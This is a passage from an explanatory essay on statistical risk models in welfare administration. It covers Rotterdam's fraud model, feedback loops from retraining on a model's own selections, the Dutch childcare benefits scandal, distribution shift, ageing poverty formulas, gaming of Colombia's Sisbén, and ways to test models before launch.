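Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that changing one field can produce a combination that rarely occurs, such as a person well over 60 with a small child, and that the model's score for such a record is an extrapolation. The journalists kept related fields consistent, so that nobody with children was recorded as childless. They also repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, and the results were mostly similar.

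These tests show how a trait affects the model's output, but they don't show whether that effect is mistaken. Young people might actually break the rules more often. To check, the journalists would have needed labels showing which people in the data had broken the rules, ideally for a random sample, but the city did not provide those labels.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50 per cent better than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, and the 21 per cent from the random checks is the right baseline, investigators would find breaches by about 315 of every 1,000 people selected by the model, compared with 210 of every 1,000 selected at random. The other 685 people selected by the model would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at a chart of the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".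 That is somewhat harsh, since the model would find 105 more breaches per 1,000 people, but the gain is small for a system that needs 315 facts about each person, and many of the breaches would be honest mistakes.

Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said that its own tests had also revealed bias, that it had changed the model's inputs four times, and that it suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the problem. It now regards the language inputs as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, although it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. The code included a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a certain age, gender, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used it.

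The city also defended the purpose of its checks. People on welfare must report changes in their income and household, and the longer an unreported change goes unnoticed, the more they may have to pay back. This is a good reason to find errors early, but it does not justify a particular ranking of whom to check, and it applies equally to people the model never selected.

### How a model's selections become its training data

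An agency creates a feedback loop when it retrains a model on the results of investigations that the model prompted. Suppose the constructed city trains a model on its files and treats everyone without a recorded error as having made none. The model then scores northerners at 1 per cent and southerners at 0.1 per cent. The city still carries out 2,200 investigations a year, but now investigates only the people with the highest scores, all of whom are northerners. Investigators find 110 errors in the north and none in the south, because they no longer investigate anyone there.

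The city then retrains the model on that year's results. The north's recorded rate has risen to 1.1 per cent and the south's has fallen to zero, so the next list again contains only northerners. Each northerner now faces a 22 per cent chance of investigation every year, while 500 southerners keep receiving the wrong amount.

The city's performance figures don't show this. Investigators found 110 errors a year before the city introduced the model and still find 110 a year, with the same hit rate of 5 per cent, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the model is harmless.

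Training only on investigated people prevents this version of the loop, but another version can start by chance. Suppose investigators find six errors in the 200 southern cases instead of ten. The south's estimated rate is then 3 per cent against the north's 5, so the city sends all its investigators north. With no new southern cases, the south's estimate stays at 3 per cent. If they instead find 14 errors, the estimate is 7 per cent, the city sends its investigators south, and within a year they have found that the true rate is 5. An agency that trains its model only on investigated people therefore tends to discover when it has overrated a group's risk, after subjecting that group to extra investigations, but may never discover when it has underrated one.

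### The formal argument, from policing

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop mathematically for software that sends police patrols to places where police have recorded crime before. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

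Suppose the districts have the same crime rate and 90 per cent of the balls are red. Police go to the red district nine days in ten, so on average nine in ten new balls are red, which appears to confirm the 90 per cent. But the balls reflect how often police visited each district as well as what they found there. In the long run the proportion of red balls settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely.

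If the crime rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. If patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second district. A split in proportion to crime would be roughly 48 to 52.

One correction is to discard some of the records. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in the red district and 10 per cent in the black one, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find in the red district and 10 per cent of those in the black. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected system sent every patrol to the busier of two districts, while the corrected one sent about 57 per cent there, which was the proper share. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but did not remove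 it.

In this urn model, the police draw balls at random, so even a neglected district gets an occasional visit, whereas an agency that investigates only the highest scores can stop visiting a group altogether. But a benefits office often receives information that does not depend on its investigators, such as employers' wage records, which can show errors among people with low scores. The proof assumes that police on the spot find crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail without that assumption, which would not hold if investigators searched some homes more thoroughly than others.

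### Whether random selection breaks the loop

In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) tested two ways for an insurer to choose which claims to investigate. The first is to always investigate the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The second is to pick claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to that probability. A claim scored at 50 per cent is then ten times as likely to be picked as one scored at 5 per cent, but the lower-scored claim can still be investigated.

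In their simulation, each claim has two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1, and each characteristic has a true weight of 1. The insurer initially believes the weights are 2 and 1, and updates its estimates after each of 1,000 investigations. Under the first strategy, the insurer always picks a claim with the maximum value on both characteristics. Such claims show only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as 1 and 1, so the estimates settle on wrong values that further investigations can't correct. Under the randomized strategy, the insurer sees a variety of claims and the estimates converge on the true weights.

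This is encouraging, but the simulated insurer already knew the right form of the formula and only had to find its weights. Revelas and colleagues do not prove that the randomized strategy always works. In a second simulation, they tried Thompson sampling, a well-known alternative. Their version divided claims into 50 groups and estimated each group's fraud rate separately. It was slow to learn about the groups with little fraud because it rarely sampled them. Exploration guided by current estimates can therefore still neglect people whom the model rates as low-risk.

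Estimates from randomly selected cases must also account for each case's chance of selection. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) is a theoretical paper about choosing among options using cheap automatic scores and human audits. It proves that when the scores determine which cases people audit, a simple estimate can stay wrong however many audits they carry out. The remedy is to weight each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the constructed city, each investigated northerner had a one-in-five chance of selection and so stands for five people, while each investigated southerner had a one-in-50 chance and stands for 50. The 100 northern errors and the ten southern ones then each give an estimate of 500, which is correct.

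The weighting fails if a group had no chance of selection, because the data contain no cases from it to weight. The agency must also know the chances of selection, which it can calculate for a lottery but not for anonymous tips, so Rotterdam could not have corrected all its data this way.

A large enough random sample removes the distortion that comes from choosing whom to investigate, but it doesn't correct errors in what officials record as fraud. If they treat a missing form as fraud, they will do so in a random sample as well. Amnesty International argues in its 2026 study of risk profiling that more data can never completely remove bias from such models, because the bias comes from society and from how officials collect information. That is right about what officials record, but too pessimistic about the choice of whom to investigate.

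### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The best-known case of a model retrained on its own selections comes from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office also used a "risk classification model" for childcare and housing benefits. Every month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and staff examined as many of the highest-scoring as they had time for.

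A letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, describes how the algorithm scored applications for childcare benefit. The inputs included income, debts to the benefits office, age, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from the home. Staff chose the possible inputs, and the algorithm calculated the cut-offs and weights from thousands of applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. A low parental contribution to the childcare costs, for example, raised the score considerably. The average score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

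One input recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. According to the letter, the office included this input for two reasons. There had been a recent case of organized fraud involving Bulgarians, and staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes found the forms difficult and made more mistakes.

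The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the use of nationality in childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households were receiving. In July 2020 it ruled that this use was unlawful and discriminatory, partly because the office had less intrusive options, and it later imposed a fine. The office had already removed the input, in October 2018 for childcare benefit and after April 2019 for housing benefit. In a later letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) disclosed that the model had another input linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office used to work out how long someone had been in the country.

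Accounts of the model's "self-learning" part differ. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes an algorithm that learned from experience "independently and autonomously" and changed how it worked without programmers specifying the changes. The 2021 letter describes what amounts to periodic retraining, with staff sometimes adding or removing an input. Officials' findings on selected applications, along with some cases picked at random, became new examples. At each refresh, the algorithm recalculated the weights, and inputs that no longer helped with prediction dropped out. Both accounts agree that nobody set the weights by hand and that the officials who handled an application could not see why the model had selected it. According to the letter, they did not even know the score. Amnesty's complaint about accountability therefore holds whichever description of the learning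 is right.

According to the benefits office's follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry that year found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and made no correction for bias. The ministry, however, had said that the office kept only inputs with predictive value. Both claims could be true if an input predicted what officials had previously marked as incorrect but not who was actually entitled to the benefit.

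The ministry also says that the influence of nationality shrank over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. A runaway loop would have increased that influence. The claim comes from the organization that ran the model, but it is plausible. The examples were applications that officials had examined, and an agency that checks a group too often also collects many correct applications from it. If the ministry is right, the correction took more than five years, and the applicants who supplied those correct examples had their benefits delayed.

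It did not make the selection even, either. In the 2022 analysis of about 79,000 people whose applications officials examined between 2014 and 2019, single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry attributes part of this to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but accepts that bias may also have contributed. It stresses that nationality alone could never get an application selected. Discrimination is still possible, because when many factors are added together, a small addition for nationality can push some people over the threshold.

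### Harm from the selection and harm from the rules

The model helped determine whose application an official examined, but not what the official then did, which in this scandal was often ruinous. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that it could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it because of a missing document or a small unpaid part of the parental contribution. A missing signature could leave parents owing a large sum, due immediately. Amnesty International, whose 2021 report focuses on the model, explicitly does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

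*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* examines whether officials were harsher on people selected by the model. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. Staff reviewed 1,200 of these files and 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for documents, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Without a reminder, the next step was to reduce or stop the benefit.

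The benefits office was examining its own conduct, though two outside professors oversaw the work. The comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable, and the one for childcare consisted of people the office had selected because their benefits were high. The study therefore shows only that the office treated people about as badly after other checks as after those prompted by the model. It also did not test whether the model had selected the right people.

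Of the 80,000 or more people selected, about 5,500 are also officially recognized victims of the scandal. Since the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, most of the victims probably did not get into trouble through this selection. Officials also passed the scores to teams investigating suspected fraud, although the ministry had at first denied this. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

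The model made the risk of being examined unequal, but the rules caused most of the harm that could follow an examination. Under gentler rules, the same model would still have delayed payments, sometimes by months for new applicants, and singled out people without Dutch nationality. If the office had applied the same rules without a model, it would have ruined other families, chosen in some other way.

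The rules may also have damaged the model. The ministry admits that officials wrongly corrected some benefits because applicants had not sent documents or the office had failed to record them properly. The office used the results of its checks as training examples, so an application marked "incorrect" because a civil servant lost a letter could teach the model to select more people like that applicant.

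## What happens when the claimants, the economy or the benefit rules change?

Even a model trained on a large random sample with correct labels reflects only the period its cases come from. Since then, a factory may have closed, rents may have doubled, or parliament may have raised an income limit. A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now scores.

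### Who applies, and what is correct for them

Statisticians write x for the facts on a claimant's record and y for the correct answer, such as whether the person will be out of work for a year. The joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x) is how common each kind of record is among the people the agency deals with. P(y given x) is how often a given answer is correct for people with that kind of record.

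Suppose a car plant closes and 3,000 experienced welders register as unemployed. Statisticians call this change in the mix of claimants, P(x), covariate shift. If welders still find work as quickly as they used to, the model's estimates for them are as good as before. But if few welders had registered in the past, the model has to extrapolate for thousands of people at once, and its estimates may be unreliable.

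Now suppose that no plant closes, but the region's shipyards buy robots and stop hiring welders. The same kinds of people register as before, but welders who used to be unemployed for four months are now unemployed for fourteen. P(y given x) has changed, which is called concept shift. The model's predictions are now wrong for some of the most common kinds of cases in its training data, and a check for unusual records would not flag them.

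A third term, label shift, means a change in P(y), the overall share of people with a given outcome. *Drift Happens*, a 2026 study of how models age, treats it as a separate dimension of change, but either of the other two shifts can cause it. A rise in long unemployment spells could mean that more claimants are welders or that there are fewer jobs for each welder. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) write in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of all three.

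A change in the base rate can also alter how a model treats two groups. Suppose a fraud model flags 60 per cent of people who have an overpayment and 10 per cent of people who don't, and 5 per cent of both younger and older claimants have one. The model flags 12.5 per cent of each group (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1). Then irregular shift work spreads among younger claimants, and 15 per cent of them have an overpayment. If the model's two error rates stay the same, it now flags 17.5 per cent of younger claimants, and the share of those flagged who have an overpayment rises from 24 to 51 per cent.

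An honest young claimant still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, so a fairness check that compares error rates would find no change, while one that compares the share of each group flagged would report a new disparity. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a model that does better than chance cannot flag equal shares of the groups both before and after the change with the same thresholds, unless the base rates move in a particular proportion.

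### A higher income limit

A change in benefit law is the clearest case of concept shift. Suppose a benefit is open to people who earn up to 1,500 euros a month, and on 1 January the limit rises to 1,800. Before the change, 60 per cent of the claimants whom investigators checked in the 1,500 to 1,800 euro band had an overpayment. The others had deductions that brought them under the limit. After the change, only 5 per cent of people in the band have an overpayment.

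If the agency's written rule is to check anyone above the limit, an official can correct it the same day by changing one number.

A decision tree that flags any group with an estimated rate above 50 per cent will flag everyone in this band until it has learned from cases decided under the new law. Suppose each investigation takes three months, the number of cases is the same each month, and the agency refits the tree every quarter, adding the new cases to two years of old ones.

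| Refit at the end of | Months of new cases available | Estimated rate in the band | Flags everyone in the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| June | 3 | 54% | Yes |
| September | 6 | 49% | No |

The first refit has no new cases in its training data. The second has some, but old cases outnumber them eight to one. If 200 claimants a month fall in the band, the agency investigates 1,800 people in nine months, of whom 1,710 have done nothing wrong.

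Analysts who know about the reform can do much better. If the files hold enough detail, they could work out which old cases would have been overpayments under the new law and correct the labels. Or they could have designed the model to use income as a percentage of the current limit instead of income in euros, so that the input would change as soon as the limit did. Both approaches depend on someone recognising how the reform affects the model, which is easy for income and harder for, say, a new definition of cohabitation that affects a dozen inputs indirectly.

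Written rules lose much of this advantage when the economy changes rather than the law, because the agency gets no official notice when, for example, shipyards stop hiring welders. A points table that treats welders as easy to place will stay wrong until someone notices and changes the score. A model that the employment service refits every year on new outcomes will reflect the change, though late. In fraud detection, even regular refitting may not correct the model, because the new outcomes come only from people the agency chose to investigate.

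### How much accuracy models lose

Gardner and his co-authors built TableShift, a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, to measure such losses. Each task involves training a model on some groups of people and testing it on others. Three of the tasks concern social protection in the United States. The figures are for the best of the well-tuned tree models.

| What the model predicts | Difference between training and test groups | Change in accuracy |
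|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance, among people on low incomes | Disability | −14.5 points |
| Food stamps, among households with children | Region | −2.4 points |
| Unemployment | Education | −1.3 points |

The large loss on health insurance did not come from a shortage of data. *LimiX* (2025), a later paper that reuses the task, counts about four million people in the training set. Disability can itself qualify an American for public insurance, so the correct prediction can differ between a disabled and a non-disabled person with the same low income, and data on one group reveal little about the other.

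Models lost far less accuracy when predicting food stamp receipt in a different region. This is somewhat reassuring for an agency that wants to use a model in a neighbouring region. But Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so we can't tell from their collection how often shifts do harm. In the food stamp and insurance tasks, the models also predict whether people receive a benefit, not whether the law entitles them to it.

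The researchers compared 19 methods, including several designed to withstand distribution shift. None closed the gaps. Those that narrowed them mostly did so by becoming less accurate on the familiar groups, which does not help people in the unfamiliar ones.

### Different people or different answers?

In TableShift, losses were largest where the overall share of positive outcomes had changed most, and they had no clear relationship with concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, reached a different conclusion using census and traffic data. They examined 169 cases in which a model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy when applied to another place or period, and tried to divide each loss between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y given x).

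To do this, they gave more weight to the kinds of records that are common in both places. If a model does worse in the new place even on these shared records, the same kinds of records must have different outcomes there. That part of the loss comes from a change in P(y given x), the probability of an outcome given a record. The rest comes from kinds of records that are more common in one place than the other.

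Changed answers were the main cause in at least 80 per cent of the cases (the paper gives both 80 and 87). For example, a model of public health insurance trained in Nebraska lost 16.5 points in Louisiana, and 62 per cent of that loss came from changed answers. American states set many of their own rules for public insurance, so using a model in a different state is a little like using it after a sudden change in the law.

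The pattern was different for changes over time. When the researchers trained an insurance model on data from 2010 and tested it on data from 2017, it lost 6.4 points, and changes in the right answers accounted for only 13 per cent of the loss. This is surprising, because many states opened public insurance to more low-income adults in 2014. One pair of years is not enough to show that reforms matter little, but the result is a reason not to assume that ageing models fail mainly because the right answers have changed.

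The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. A change in P(y given x) can also change P(y), as in the disability example, so what TableShift measured as label shift may partly be concept shift.

The studies also differ on whether models that are more accurate in the setting they were trained for are also more accurate in a new one. In TableShift they usually were, but that trend combines 15 tasks and may arise because some tasks are easier than others in both settings. When Liu and his co-authors compared many models on a single change of place or time, the link was much weaker if people with the same recorded characteristics tended to have different outcomes in the new setting. Accuracy in Nebraska explained 37 to 38 per cent of the variation in accuracy in Louisiana, whereas accuracy in 2010 explained 75 per cent of the variation in accuracy in 2017.

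Liu and colleagues suspect that the same record can call for a different answer in another place because the records lack facts that matter, such as local economic and political conditions. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024), which examines 7,650 moves between places, gives the same explanation and adds that the original data may be a poor guide to the new setting. This is the refuge problem described earlier on a larger scale, since an algorithm cannot learn from a fact that no field records. The 2023 study found that even a small labelled sample from the new setting helps a lot.

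### Newer models have the same problem

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of model that neither TableShift nor the 2023 study by Liu and co-authors tested. Developers train them in advance on a huge number of real or artificial tables. An agency then gives the model some labelled cases along with the new case, and the model makes a prediction without being refitted. This could shorten the delay after a reform, because analysts would only need to replace the old labelled cases with new ones, though they would still have to wait for the new labels.

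In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks, though not the welfare ones. Performance mostly fell under distribution shift, by up to six percentage points on the ranking measure used in the Catalan comparison. A few results improved slightly, so the paper's conclusion that all nine models get worse is too strong. The losses were largest on a task that predicts lead in children's blood, where the training and test groups differed in household poverty.

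*Beyond IID* (2026), a broader comparison, covers 142 datasets and 11 models. Foundation models were competitive on predictions about later periods with up to 100,000 training rows. Older methods, including tree models, did better on very large datasets and on predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. An agency may gain some accuracy by choosing a newer method, but no method in either comparison makes distribution shift harmless. Liu and colleagues similarly found, in the 2024 revision of their study, that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

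### How fast a poverty formula ages

The best evidence on how tools used in social protection lose accuracy as they age concerns proxy means tests, formulas that estimate a household's poverty from details such as its roof and its size. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, used ten years of surveys from four African countries. The formulas had an average error rate of 42.4 per cent even with up-to-date data, and each year without an update added 1.7 percentage points.

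The error rate here is the share of the poorest households that the formula leaves out. It is also the share of selected households that were wrongly selected, because the number of places is fixed and each of them takes a place from a household that should have had it. Programmes typically go five to eight years between updates. If the error rate rose by 1.7 percentage points a year, it would reach about 51 per cent after five years and 56 per cent after eight.

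Aiken and colleagues later extended the study to six countries and described their method in a preliminary draft. They used repeated surveys of the same households. They fitted a formula to some households' answers from one round, used it to rank other households by their answers in that round, and compared the ranking with what those households consumed years later. Having several rounds also let them combine an old formula with new household data, or a new formula with old household data.

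This allowed them to separate two kinds of ageing. The model's weights may be out of date, for example because a mobile phone no longer indicates wealth, or a household's record may be out of date, for example because its roof has since collapsed. Old records added roughly 1.9 points of error a year, compared with 0.7 for old weights. The two effects overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their sum. The draft cites a study of Rwanda in which at least one recorded fact changed for 99.9 per cent of households within four years.

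Refitting the model therefore solves the smaller part of the problem, but it is cheaper than updating the records. In the median country, a new consumption survey for refitting costs about 1.3 million dollars, while revisiting all registered households costs about 31 million. The researchers weighed these costs against the benefits that go to the wrong households and concluded that most programmes should update both the formula and the records every one to three years. For programmes that pay very little, an update every six to ten years is enough.

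Gradient boosting, a more complex method, started out slightly more accurate than linear regression, but all the methods lost accuracy at similar rates. If anything, the simple linear models declined slightly more slowly.

Countries also differ widely around the average. In the six-country draft, the error rate of a programme for the poorest 30 per cent rose by 0.8 points a year in Tanzania and by 3.9 in Uganda. Earlier studies found a loss of about two points a year in Burkina Faso, but little or none over short periods in Bolivia and Sri Lanka. The draft by Aiken and colleagues includes only households that took part in every survey round, so it leaves out those that formed or broke up between rounds, whose records probably go out of date fastest.

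### Sudden shocks

A crisis is harder to plan for than gradual ageing. When a drought or a lockdown cuts a family's income, the family usually still has the same house, schooling and number of children, so a formula built on these facts gives it the same score as before. A post on the World Bank's data blog reports this problem in models that estimate national poverty when a survey has not measured consumption. The inputs hardly change when living standards fall, so the models miss the rise in poverty. A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help, because it relies on the same inputs.

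The COVID-19 pandemic was a shock of this kind. Togo's government had no social registry, so it used machine learning to choose recipients for part of its emergency cash programme, Novissi. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, matched the answers with data on their phone use, and trained a model to estimate poverty from that data. The government could then rank mobile subscribers without visiting them.

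Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated this in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (*Nature*, 2022). The phone model excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people it should have reached than targeting whole areas, the government's other realistic option. It would have excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a full registry. The model was a good choice for a country without a registry during a pandemic, but an up-to-date survey of every household would have been better. It also could not reach anyone without a phone.

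*Moving targets* estimates that a fresh proxy means test outperforms the phone model by ten percentage points for the poorest 30 per cent. At a loss of 1.7 points a year, the test would lose that lead in about six years, after which phone data might be the better choice. This assumes that the phone model is also fresh, because the link between phone use and poverty can shift as tariffs change and people switch to messaging apps.

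*Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018) found that the same method worked in both Rwanda and Afghanistan, but that a model trained in one country could not estimate wealth in another. An aid agency could therefore use the method in a new emergency but would have to collect new labels there to train the model.

More recent work in Bangladesh supports a limited role for phone data. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared a phone model, a proxy means test and community nominations. The proxy means test was the most accurate. The phone model was more cost-effective when a programme had a small budget and many households to screen, and the researchers estimate it would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

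There is less evidence from the pandemic on jobseeker models. The Catalan random forest was trained on spells that began no later than 2020, but it still ranked people much better than the points table did in the changed labour market of 2022. Its fixed-budget threshold flagged only a slightly larger share of people than in the earlier data. These results do not show how such a model would have performed in April 2020, when waiters suddenly lost their jobs and had excellent work histories of the kind that had always meant a quick return to work.

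### When people learn the formula

The changes discussed so far had causes unrelated to the model. But when a score determines who gets money, people also have a reason to change the data used to calculate it.

Colombia's Sisbén used an interview to give households a poverty score from 0 to 100, and many programmes accepted only households scoring below 47. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover examined the distribution of scores around that cut-off. Living conditions vary gradually across a country, so about as many households should score just below 47 as just above it. The scores had no sharp break there in the early years, but after 1997, when local officials received the formula, a large group of households appeared just below the cut-off.

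Much of the manipulation seems to have come from officials rather than households. The break at 47 was larger in municipalities with close mayoral elections, where a politician had more to gain from handing out benefits. Some politicians had timed interviews around elections even before they knew the formula. Few applicants could have got a score just below the cutoff by themselves, but an official who knew how many points each answer carried could see which one to change.

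Statisticians had derived the Sisbén weights from data, but officials could manipulate the scores because they could add up the points by hand. They could have done the same if a committee had invented every weight, so this was not a failure of machine learning. Legislated rules have the same problem. If a benefit stops at 1,500 euros a month, some people will turn down an extra shift that would take them to 1,510, and others will ask to be paid in cash.

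Manipulation is a kind of concept shift. When researchers survey households to fit a formula, nobody gains by hiding a motorbike. Once officials use the formula to decide who gets paid, "no motorbike" on a form is weaker evidence of poverty than it was in the survey. Refitting the formula on the new forms can update its weights, but people may then adapt to the new weights.

Colombia later kept Sisbén's income parameters confidential, probably in part because of the manipulation. Secrecy makes scores harder to manipulate, but it also prevents honest households from checking theirs, and it tends to fail once thousands of officials use a system.

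### A formula that expects to be gamed

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, presents a method for choosing a formula's weights that assumes people know the formula and accounts for how they will react to it.

Suppose an aid programme adds w points for each unit of some behaviour, such as making short calls, and each point is worth one dollar to the applicant. Changing the behaviour by s units costs the applicant effort worth c × s² / 2, so small changes are easy and large ones increasingly hard. The applicant gains w × s − c × s² / 2, which is greatest when

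s = w / c

People therefore change a behaviour more if it has a large weight or is easy to fake. Their scores rise by w × s, or w² / c.

If faking were equally hard for everybody (the same c), all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The ranking is distorted because c varies between people. With a weight of 4, someone with a c of 2 gains eight points, while someone with a c of 16 gains one. The programme then rewards people who are good at faking, who may not be the poorest. Halving the weight halves the useful information in the score but cuts these distortions to a quarter, because they are proportional to the square of the weight. The method looks for the best balance, which usually means smaller weights on behaviours that some people can fake easily.

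The researchers tested this in a field experiment in Kenya, using an app that recorded how participants used their phones. They first paid participants to change particular behaviours, which showed how hard each one was to fake. They then paid them according to formulas that classified them by their phone use. When participants knew the formula, the formulas designed to account for manipulation did better than standard ones.

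An agency could therefore publish a formula without giving up all its accuracy, but it would first have to measure how easily people can change each input, and this can shift over time. If a website starts telling applicants which answers to give, faking becomes easier for everyone who reads it. The method also loses some accuracy if nobody manipulates the inputs. It deals with applicants who change their behaviour, which is a different problem from officials recording false answers, as some apparently did in Colombia.

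### Predictions that change the outcome

Predictions can alter outcomes even if nobody is gaming the system. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a name and a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using the model changes the distribution of the data it is supposed to predict. In place of a model's average error on a fixed set of cases, they consider

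PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, z for a case with its outcome, ℓ for the size of the error on that case, and E for the average. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when the agency uses a model with those weights. In ordinary training, D does not depend on the weights.

Suppose a group of jobseekers would be out of work for 12 months on average without help. Counsellors give more help to people with longer predicted spells of unemployment, and this help shortens the actual spell by half a month for each month predicted. The first model correctly learns the 12-month average from past data. The group therefore gets a lot of help and finds work after six months on average, so the model looks badly wrong even though the help is working.

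The employment service then retrains the model, which now predicts six months for the group. Counsellors therefore give the group half as much help, and its members stay unemployed for nine months. The next version predicts nine months, and the group stays unemployed for 7.5. With further retraining, the prediction and the outcome both settle at eight months. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining settles in this way if people's outcomes react weakly enough to the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. If each additional month predicted shortened unemployment by more than a month, the swings in this example would grow instead.

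A written points table would go through the same cycle if officials revised it every year using the latest outcomes. In both cases, the most accurate prediction is not the most useful one. The jobseekers were out of work for eight months when the prediction was right and six months when it was wrong.

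## Can testing before launch reveal these failures?

Some failures appear only once a model is in use, for example when counsellors' help changes the outcome that the model predicted. Others, such as inflated scores for women in refuges, are present from the day analysts fit the model. Testing could reveal these before launch, depending on which cases the testers use.

### The usual test

Analysts usually test a model on past cases that they randomly held back from training. This test is a poor guide to how the model will handle unforeseen cases, because the held-back cases come from the same files as the training cases. Both sets cover the same years and benefit rules, and investigators overlooked the same kinds of people in both. Both sets also contain officials' recording mistakes, so a model can score higher on the test by reproducing them.

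Failures in rare cases also barely change a model's overall accuracy. Suppose 10,000 held-out claimants include 20 people living in refuges, and the model is right about 85 per cent of everyone else but wrong about all 20. Its overall accuracy is then 84.8 per cent instead of 85. Testing the 20 separately would expose the problem, provided that the data identifies them. But even getting all 20 right would be weak evidence that the model works for people in refuges, because a model that is wrong about 14 per cent of them has about a one-in-20 chance of doing so.

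### Harder tests

A better test trains the model on earlier years and tests it on later ones, as Junquera and Kern did in Catalonia. The result then reflects whatever changed in between. The gap between the two periods should be as long as the gap between the training cases and the people the model will score in use. If the outcome takes a year to observe and the agency refits the model every two years, then just before each refit the model will be scoring people three years after its newest training cases, so a test with a one-year gap would make it look too good. Analysts can also choose years on either side of a known reform or recession, but they cannot test the model on a reform that parliament has not yet passed.

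They can also remove a whole region or group from the training data and test the model on the people they removed. Repeating this for each region and looking at the worst result gives a rough idea of how badly the model might do somewhere new, though the next unfamiliar group may differ in another way. In the benchmark tests described earlier, the loss ranged from about one percentage point to more than 14, depending on which group the researchers left out. The method requires a field that defines the group and known outcomes for its members.

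Testers can also use invented case files, which can cover situations with no past examples. A refuge worker could write up the woman who moved eight times, and a claimant who cares for a relative could write up a household like their own. Testers would enter each file, then change one fact at a time to see which facts change the score. They can judge the results without knowing whether the invented person was overpaid, as long as they agree beforehand on what would be unreasonable. For example, they might agree that moving between refuges should never be enough to prompt a home visit. They will also discover if the form has no field for refuges. However, invented files cannot show how common a failure is, and their writers can only include situations they think of.

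The last test, often called a shadow test, is to run the model alongside current practice. The model scores real new applications while staff, who don't see the scores, work as before. This tests it on today's applicants and their incomplete records, but it is hard to find out whether the model or the caseworkers were right. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and the model flags 100, with 40 in common. Ordinary work produces outcomes for the caseworkers' 70 but not for the 60 that only the model flagged. To compare the two, the agency has to investigate those 60 as well, along with a random sample of the 870 that neither flagged. Even then, it won't learn how staff or claimants behave once the scores are used in decisions.

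### Amsterdam's Smart Check

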